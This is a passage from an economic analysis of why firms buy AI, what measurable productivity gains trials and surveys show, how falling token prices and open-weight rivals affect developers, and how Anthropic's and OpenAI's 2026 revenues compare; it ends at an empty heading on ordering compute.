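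The model has *N* identical firms. Replacing one worker saves *s* and costs the sector *ℓ* in lost sales, of which the firm itself bears only *ℓ/N*. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Unless a firm automates everything or nothing, it chooses to automate this share of its tasks:

(*s* − *ℓ/N*) / *k*

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss and choose:

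(*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

Some numbers from the paper illustrate the size of the gap. A worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so *s* is 70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay, leaving a loss of 70. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so *ℓ* is 35. With seven firms, each bears 5 of that 35. The extra cost of integrating AI rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest.

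A firm acting alone gains 65 from each replacement before integration costs, so it automates until integrating the next task costs 65, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would stop at 35%. Profit per original employee rises by about 1.6 when they act alone and 6.1 when they decide together, so competition costs them nearly three quarters of the possible gain. It also lets the AI supplier sell almost twice as much automation.

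Firms in this example still do slightly better than they would with no AI. If integration were free and the lost sales exceeded the saving, competing firms would replace every worker and all earn less than before, as in the original two-firm game. Promises to replace fewer workers would not help, because each firm would profit by breaking them.

These results depend heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they find new jobs at their old pay, the gap between 65% and 35% disappears. If their new jobs pay more, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers are more likely to lose income, because displaced workers have suffered lasting falls in earnings in the past.

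The assumption that workers spend half their income in the sector is harder to accept for any single industry. Former claims clerks buy only a tiny share of an insurer's policies, so the model fits consumer businesses as a whole better. The model also requires large job losses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, but the finance chiefs in the Duke survey expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. The danger the model describes would grow with automation, but the model is weak evidence about why firms have bought AI so far.

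### Buying early in order to learn

A firm that loses money on AI today may still be making a good decision. Suppose an insurer can spend $1 million on a trial that will save nothing this year, and next year's models have a 30% chance of being able to handle most of its claims. If they can, the insurer will gain $10 million in the first year if it has already organised its data and trained its staff, but $5 million if it starts from nothing. The head start has an expected value of 30% of $5 million, or $1.5 million, which is more than the trial costs. The insurer should go ahead even though the trial will probably lead to nothing, and even if it faces no pressure from rivals or its board.

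IBM found in 2025 that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return, but a high failure rate is normal when trials are cheap and the occasional success is valuable. Most firms can afford to experiment. In the Duke survey, the median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm $12,500.

Waiting also has advantages. A firm that waits can learn from other firms' mistakes and avoids training staff to work around weaknesses that the next model may not have. In the Duke survey, 42% of the firms that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025 said the technology was too immature. A manager can describe almost any failed project as a lesson, so the learning argument is easy to abuse. It is more convincing when the firm decided in advance what it wanted to find out and then dropped the trials that failed.

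Many customers probably buy AI to learn about it, but this motive probably explains a much smaller share of developers' revenue. The heaviest spenders among Ramp's customers typically pay thousands of dollars per employee per month, which is a lot to spend on an experiment. These firms more likely believe that AI is already worth the money, or that it is too risky to stop while their competitors continue.

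The part of demand that comes from learning depends on what firms expect of future models. If the insurer lowered its estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 30% to 10%, the head start would be worth only $500,000, and the insurer would cancel the $1 million trial even though its current model had not changed.

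## What firms gain from using AI

It is hard to tell whether a firm benefits from buying AI, because AI can make a task much faster while barely changing the firm's results.

### From a task to an economy

The same AI tool can save much of the time spent on certain tasks but raise a firm's output by less, and the economy's by less still. At a hypothetical insurer, reading invoices, drafting letters and similar tasks fill 20% of working hours, and AI cuts the time they take by 30%, which frees 6% of all hours. If staff spend half of the freed time settling more claims, and the rest checking the model's answers and waiting for other departments, the insurer's output rises by about 3%. If firms like this one employ a quarter of the country's workers and other firms gain nothing, the economy's output rises by about 0.75%.

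A firm's gain can also overstate the economy's if it comes from taking a rival's customers, as in the earlier example of two insurers. It can understate the economy's gain too, because an insurer that passes its savings on to policyholders may produce more without earning more. ITPro cites an estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) over a decade, or about 0.15 points a year.

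A 3% productivity gain can justify what most firms spend on AI, but not the spending that brings developers most of their revenue. The median firm among Ramp's customers pays about $200 per employee per year for AI, and 3% of a $60,000 salary is $1,800. The median firm in the top 1% of spenders pays about $122,000 per employee. An employee who costs that firm $250,000 a year would have to become almost 50% more productive to cover that expense, unless the AI is part of a product that the firm sells.

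### Seven trials at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how generative AI affected sales in seven randomised trials that a large cross-border online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. In each trial, a random group of customers (or products, in one case) got a version of the service with generative AI, and the rest got the existing version. Prices stayed the same, so a difference in sales between the two groups most likely came from the AI.

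A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. AI that interpreted search queries and AI that wrote product descriptions each raised sales by roughly 2% to 3%. One use in advertising had no detectable effect on sales. The researchers lacked detailed sales data for two other uses, but AI help for sellers contesting reversed card payments raised their success rate by 15%, and live chat translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%.

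These differences depend heavily on what the AI replaced. Customers without the chatbot had no live help before buying, so the 16.3% reflects the value of having any assistant. Human assistants might have sold as much, but at a higher cost. The search tool had to improve on a system that already used machine learning.

Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses of AI that raised sales together added $4.6 to $5.2 in sales per consumer per year. That is about $500 million a year for every 100 million consumers, though much less in profit. Customers bought more often but did not spend more per order. They also did not return more goods or give lower ratings, so there is no sign that the AI led them to buy things they regretted. Some of the extra sales may have come from other shops, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition could offset the gains if the whole industry adopts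 AI.

The retailer's managers had picked the uses they thought most promising. Two of the researchers consulted for the retailer and a third worked there. Still, the company acted as if it trusted the results, expanding from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 in 2025. Its requests to proprietary AI tools rose twentyfold between 2024 and 2025.

### Programmers before coding agents

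Most trials of AI with office staff have involved programmers, whose departments also account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can classify. In an early experiment, programmers with GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed, finished a small web programming task 55.8% faster than those without it. At work, programmers also attend meetings, read old code and wait for colleagues' approval, so the overall gain should be smaller.

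A larger trial, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, found that developers using AI completed 26% more tasks on average. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable. The effect also varied by firm. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval, rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

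Experience also mattered in customer support, which is closer to the work of an insurer's claims desk. AI raised productivity there by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The paper notes that all of this research tested first-generation tools, which completed text or answered questions but could not carry out a task alone.

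METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed a total of 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

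The slowdown METR found is consistent with the 26% gain, because METR studied the kind of programmer who gained least in the larger trial. The programmers' misjudgement may matter more than the slowdown itself, because if skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, survey answers about how much AI helps need to be checked against other evidence.

### What coding agents changed

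The tools then improved quickly. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that later models needed far less guidance than those available at the start of the trial. The participant also found it much harder to believe that AI was still a hindrance.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

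METR considers these results unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One did not submit tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many tasks where AI would have helped most. A participant in the first trial also held back important or daunting tasks, so the same problem may have affected the original finding of a 19% slowdown.

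As trials become harder to run, researchers have turned to companies' records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of approved pull requests per engineer within a year. The company nearly doubled it in the tenth month.

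He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also put no limit on AI spending, and He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Gains were largest in newer code and barely present in the oldest, so a large insurer with decades-old systems may gain little.

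### Why more code brings fewer extra products

At this company, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more changes than people did. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, so the extra speed did not visibly harm quality. Other firms seem to have fared worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records of 22,000 developers up to May 2026 from the analytics company Faros AI. In those records, individual output rose, but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

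Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gain through each stage of production. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. Adopting autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone) had these estimated effects:

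| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since a model can easily write more than necessary. But the increase keeps shrinking after that first step, and releases, the versions users can install, rose by only 30%.

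Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work that arrives from the stage before, *A*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one can do little to make up for a lack of the other. If both have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is:

*Y* = (½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *A* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, *Y* rises to 1.21. If AI multiplies the code by ten, *Y* rises to 1.26, and even an unlimited amount of code would not raise it further. But if AI also made each hour of review and testing twice as productive, *Y* would double. In this model, the next large gain has to come from making the work that people still do more productive.

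Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. People may not want the new apps, or may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies sell to each other and software they build for themselves, which is where an insurer's gains would be.

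Time saved can overstate what firms gain from AI, because some of the faster work is less important. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time saved by coding agents as an upper bound on the gain.

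Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier 40-point error, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and judged that both had overstated the change.

### What shows up in company accounts

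If AI made staff much more productive, firms that use it heavily might earn more per employee. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for this pattern in ten years of data on the largest American public companies. They had a language model score the passages about AI in each company's annual report from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4. Most insurers scored 3 and none scored 5.

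Yu and colleagues found no significant association between a company's score and its revenue per employee. They caution that this does not establish cause. Firms with less productive staff may be more eager to buy AI, which would hide a real benefit. A 3% gain would also be easy to miss, because revenue per employee varies much more than that between, say, an oil company and a restaurant chain. The data run from 2016 to 2025, so they mostly predate coding agents.

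Among technology firms in the study, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve, in which profits dip during early adoption and then rise. But since 2023 the top score has gone to companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which were very profitable long before they sold or used generative AI, so their higher margins may not be a result of AI.

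In a survey of executives in four countries, Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% saw no effect from AI on sales per employee over the previous three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports an average gain of 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways in the Duke survey of American finance chiefs. The first was to take the change in revenue that executives attributed to AI and subtract the change in employment they attributed to it. If AI raises revenue by 1% and cuts staff by 0.5%, for example, revenue per employee rises by about 1.5%. By this measure, the average gain was 0.6% in 2025. When the same executives were asked directly about output per worker, they reported a gain of 1.8%, according to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*. For 2026,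 they expected gains of 1.8% on the first measure and 3.0% on the second.

These small gains may reflect how little people use AI more than how well it works. American employees in the NBER summary used it for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI cut the time for that 4.5% of work by 30%, and half of the time saved went into more output, the gain would be about 0.7%. That is close to the 0.6% that the finance chiefs' answers imply, though the comparison is rough because an hour with a coding agent can replace many hours of work.

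Both executive surveys ended in January 2026, too early to reflect much use of the newest coding agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a more recent McKinsey survey from mid-2026, in which 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity and 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to it. The 37% figure had barely changed in a year, but it counts firms with a gain of any size, so it would stay the same if those firms' gains doubled. The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its impact significant was also flat, at about 6%, which is stronger evidence that large gains had not become more common.

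### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claimed that 95% of corporate AI pilots had produced no return. Newspapers and investors widely repeated the claim. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences.

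They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into successful use. The other 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded, which matches the 25% of AI projects that had delivered the expected return in IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives. About 40% of organisations reported successful use of general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT.

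The sample was small and not random, and the researchers judged success by what users and executives told them about productivity or profit, without checking company accounts. The report is reasonable evidence that custom AI projects often stalled in early 2025, but weak evidence that 95% of AI spending was wasted. It also predates the tools that now account for much of AI spending.

### Do the gains come later?

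Many economists expect a delay between buying a powerful technology and profiting from it. An insurer might use AI to read a claim in seconds, but if the claim then waits a week for a manager's signature, the customer notices no difference. To benefit, the insurer has to change who approves what, connect its databases and retrain its staff. In the first year, these changes might take 4% of working hours while AI saves 2%, so output falls. Once they are complete, the savings remain and may grow.

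Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Fortune, early office computers sometimes produced reams of needlessly detailed reports. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, after firms had spent years reorganising around computers.

Some evidence suggests a similar delay with AI. In He and colleagues' study, most of the gain came with accumulated use. McKinsey's most successful respondents stood out for having redesigned their workflows, though well-run firms might do better with any technology, and McKinsey sells advice on redesign. Baslandze and colleagues also attribute the gap between 0.6% and 1.8% to delay, and note that the productivity gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the gain in revenue per employee they expected for 2026.

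But executives may be overestimating the gain, as METR's developers did. Their forecasts are probably too high as well. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had.

Delay and overestimation explain today's figures equally well, so only later results can distinguish between them. If the finance chiefs' answers for 2026 again imply a gain of about 0.6%, and the executives in the four-country survey still see almost no gain by early 2029, delay will be a much less convincing explanation. A better test would compare similar firms that bought the same tools at the same time but differed in whether they reorganised. If the firms that reorganised were no further ahead after three or four years, a lack of reorganisation could not be what was holding the gains back.

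Supporters of the delay argument could reply that firms must reorganise again for each new generation of models. That may be true, but the argument cannot be tested unless its supporters give a date by which the gains should appear.

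## How much of the gain reaches AI developers as revenue

When AI saves a firm money, the developer receives only part of the saving. Suppose assessing a water damage claim takes $100 of a clerk's time, and a model can do the job for $2 in tokens. Automating the claim creates $100 of value. The insurer's willingness to pay, which is the most it would give for the model rather than do without it, is close to $100 if nothing else can automate the job. But the price is $2, so 10,000 claims a year bring the developer $20,000 in revenue. The developer captures 2% of the value and the insurer keeps 98%, unless competition forces it to pass some on to policyholders.

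Once a second model can do the job, the customer's willingness to pay drops and no longer depends on the labour saved. Suppose a cheaper model costs 20 cents per claim and its mistakes cost the insurer another $5 on average, while the frontier model's mistakes cost $1. The cheaper model costs $5.20 in total, so the insurer would pay up to $4.20 for the frontier model. If the cheaper model improves until its mistakes cost only $1.50, the insurer would pay at most 70 cents, and the developer would have to cut its $2 price or lose the customer, even though its model still saves $100 of labour.

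The share of the gain that AI suppliers capture is hard to estimate because the gain itself is so uncertain. The median firm among Ramp's customers pays AI suppliers about $200 a year per employee. If AI raises productivity by 3%, the gain is worth $1,800 per employee, and suppliers capture about 11% of it. If the gain is only 0.6%, as the finance chiefs' answers implied for 2025, it is worth $360, and suppliers capture more than half.

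### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) that the cost of getting an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

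If prices fell 13-fold in a year, the AI work on each claim would cost about 15 cents instead of $2. It would still save $100 of labour, so the developer's share would drop from 2% to 0.15%. The developer would earn as much as before only if use also grew 13-fold, to 130,000 claims. The insurer may not have that many, so the growth might have to come from other customers, or from jobs that were not worth automating at $2.

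The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 66% a quarter, and roughly half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. For example, processing an insurance claim may take several attempts and a person to check the result. If the check costs $5, a cheaper model barely reduces the total cost.

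Prices for the best models have not fallen as those for other models have. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices per token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed almost no downward trend for flagship models. One reason was that models that reason at length before answering cost about 31 times as much as those that do not.

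Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is between 3% and 4% of third-quarter revenue. Over the same period, the price of a fixed level of performance would have fallen by 47% on Epoch AI's trend. Most customers evidently kept buying new models at close to the old prices.

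Customers may still have paid less for each task. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus claims a 40% saving per task compared with the earlier Opus 5. A customer who saves 40% per task has to run two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount.

### Cheap rivals and the newest model

Much of the downward pressure on prices comes from open-weight models. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone with suitable chips can run them, and many companies compete to run them cheaply. The best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A developer that stopped improving its model would soon have to compete with similar models that are nearly free to use.

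Open-weight models can lower prices even for customers who never use them. An insurer negotiating with Anthropic can threaten to switch to a cheaper open-weight model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. Industry reports described Chinese prices as "anchored by DeepSeek" from early 2025, including for users who had not switched.

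Even so, most of the money goes to proprietary models. The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer and lets buyers switch between them by changing one line of text. Open-weight models account for about 48% of tokens there but only about 15% of spending, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. Proprietary models therefore earn about five times as much per token as open-weight models. In the latest month of data, 36% of the applications on OpenRouter used more than one model, which is surprisingly few given how easy it is to switch.

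*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that large differences in price between models were associated with only small differences in use. It concluded that customers use proprietary models for high-value tasks and open models for low-cost, high-volume ones. Because the study compares different models, it cannot show how a customer would respond if one model's price changed. OpenRouter's customers may also be more willing to experiment than a large insurer that buys Claude through its cloud provider.

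The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) gives another reason to doubt that open models will take over. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, he points out that frontier developers are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance, so open models have to compete with the developers' cheaper products as well as their best ones. This argument is more reassuring about the developers' market share than about their revenue, since a developer that keeps its customers by matching a very low price may not earn much from them.

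Both cheap and expensive models can sell because the insurer's mistakes cost more in some tasks than in others. The cheap model is good enough for sorting post, where a mistake costs a few cents. A mistake in a program that pays out claims could cost thousands of dollars, so a small improvement in accuracy is worth far more than the tokens cost. Developers can keep charging high prices as long as customers have valuable work that last year's models do badly.

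### What the two largest developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic receive most of the revenue from frontier models. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that the two companies earned 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups in mid-2026. That group excludes Google, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest of its business.

Epoch AI tracks both companies' run-rate revenue using company statements and press reports. The table uses the series in You and Bye up to August. Later figures for Anthropic come from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, and those for OpenAI come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

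| Run-rate revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | $30 billion |
| August (end of July for Anthropic) | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | About $50 billion | About $121 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | No figure | No figure |
| End of November | No figure | About $50 billion | No figure |

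The combined figure had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Forecasters did not expect growth to speed up further. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had projected at most fourfold growth for 2026 and that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold. Anthropic's run-rate instead grew ninefold in ten months, and OpenAI's grew about 2.4-fold in eleven months.

Anthropic's accounts give a firmer record because they count revenue it has already earned. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

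The same accounts help explain why run-rate and earned revenue differ. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, yet its run-rate at the end of October was $81 billion. Ehsan calculates that third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion. Most of the remaining difference reflects growth between the middle of that quarter and October. The run-rate rose about 14% in October, but a single month is weak evidence of a trend, and growth will slow, possibly sharply, according to the prospectus.

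Some of this revenue may also disappear. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If the company cut them all off, its revenue run-rate would fall by $4 billion to $6 billion.

Accounting differences explain only part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI subtracts the cloud company's share from some of its own. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept 20% of that portion, as in the earlier example, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $73 billion on OpenAI's basis, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion. OpenAI also keeps less than it reports, because it must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue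 until 2030, according to The Decoder.

### The dispute over OpenAI's 2026 forecast

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts, so its figures mostly come from leaks. *FT* (Rozhdestvenskaya, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarised two October 2026 reports that seemed to disagree about OpenAI's revenue for the year. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had told investors to expect $50 billion, based on its first nine months, down $20 billion from earlier forecasts. Bloomberg wrote that the company still expected $70 billion.

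Neither number looks right as revenue earned during 2026. If OpenAI's run-rate rose steadily from $21 billion in January to $50 billion at the end of September, it earned about $27 billion in those nine months. Three more months at $50 billion a year would bring the total to about $39 billion.

Both numbers make sense as run-rates if the Financial Times reported OpenAI's current pace and Bloomberg its goal, which may be what happened. OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, and $70 billion would be a plausible target for the end of December. The Wall Street Journal's figures, which Forlini relays, support this reading. By those figures, OpenAI's run-rate at the end of November was about 20% below its internal plan, which implies a plan of roughly $62 billion for that date.

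OpenAI now seems very unlikely to reach $70 billion this year on either measure. Its run-rate barely moved between September and November and would have to rise 40% in December. The Wall Street Journal attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Forlini also describes strong competition from Anthropic and Google.

### Dependence on businesses and on programmers

Anthropic gets about four fifths of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, while OpenAI has a large consumer business and is expanding into advertising. OpenAI told Fortune that its revenue run-rate from enterprise customers doubled in the third quarter, but the size of that business can't be worked out from its growth rate alone.

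Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Over the year to September, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900. About 250 of them paid more than $10 million, according to Rijo.

Much of the money also comes from programming. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can classify, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that programming makes up half of the categorized tokens on OpenRouter. The Decoder says Anthropic overtook OpenAI largely because of its coding tools.

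Office staff who do not write code bring in far less revenue than programmers. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each such user of Claude's enterprise version, according to Rijo's account of the prospectus. An insurer with 10,000 of these users would pay at most $9 million a year, and Anthropic would need about 90 million such users to reach $81 billion in annual revenue. Revenue on today's scale therefore requires either heavy users such as programmers or agents that do much more of the work in other departments.

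### Better models or wider use

You and Bye ask whether revenue is growing because of progress, in which models gain new abilities, or diffusion, in which more firms and employees use the abilities models already have. Diffusion slows once most likely users have adopted those abilities, but each new ability may start its own wave of diffusion. A developer that could rely on diffusion might stop training new models and still see its sales rise for several years.

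Past revenue offers some support for the view that progress in models drives revenue growth. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022, when its main product was the text model GPT-3. It reached a run-rate of $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The next jump came with coding agents, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to You and Bye, this growth could slow in the same way unless models cross another threshold, such as completing large projects or automating office work outside programming.

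Adoption by new firms explains little of the recent growth in revenue. The Census Bureau's adoption rate rose by less than half in eleven months, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. Because total revenue grew twelvefold, those customers now account for roughly three quarters of it. This estimate is approximate because companies calculate retention in different ways.

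Growth within a firm can still be diffusion, for instance when a tool spreads from one team to the rest of the company. But Chatterji and colleagues found that growth accelerated simultaneously among old and new customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, which suggests that the product improved. Wider use of AI alone also may not be enough to raise a single developer's revenue. More firms were adopting AI throughout the autumn, yet OpenAI's revenue run-rate stayed near $50 billion while Anthropic's rose.

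Progress therefore seems to have mattered more so far, although diffusion could come to matter more. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. They also calculate that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They do not consider that a reasonable forecast, so either growth slows well before then or AI transforms most of the economy.

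### The reaction to AI bills

By June 2026, customers were complaining openly about the cost of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that the risk of firms switching to cheaper models was "existential" for developers.

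Axios also reported a consultant's claim that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue in an average month that spring, so the claim deserves some scepticism. Smaller accidental bills are easy to believe, because an agent billed by usage can run all night without anyone approving the cost.

The complaints did not reduce total spending. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter after Axios published its article. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company had to buy extra computing capacity at a premium because demand exceeded its expectations. OpenAI's growth stalled, but after a quarter in which its enterprise run-rate doubled, so a general pullback by business customers is unlikely to be the cause.

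Anthropic gave customers $600 million in price cuts and discounts, and Ramp's heaviest spenders paid less per employee in August. A firm can also use as much AI as before and still lower its bill by sending easy work to a cheaper model and keeping the expensive one for work where mistakes matter more.

Spending might have grown even faster without the complaints. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed over the same months, but it would probably have slowed anyway after a quarter in which revenue more than doubled. The greater risk for Anthropic is that a few large customers decide to spend less. If its five largest halved their spending, its revenue would fall by about an eighth, and this could happen within weeks because most of its business customers pay by usage.

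## How expected demand becomes chips and data centres

A developer that wins a large new customer cannot immediately buy the compute to serve it, because someone first has to build a data centre, connect it to a power supply and fill it with chips. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher. It therefore placed its regular orders for the autumn of 2026 between the spring and autumn of 2025, when nobody knew how much compute customers would want.

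Forecasts that far ahead can be badly wrong. Anthropic's projection of at most fourfold growth in 2026 implied a run-rate of $36 billion by December. With only enough compute for that, it could have served less than half of the demand it had by the end of October. OpenAI's forecast was too high, and by November its sales were well below its internal plan.

Because developers order compute so early, their compute costs do not rise and fall with their sales. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The company's prospectus attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity the company had already committed to. If revenue fell, the same fixed costs would push the percentage back up.

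### How much to order

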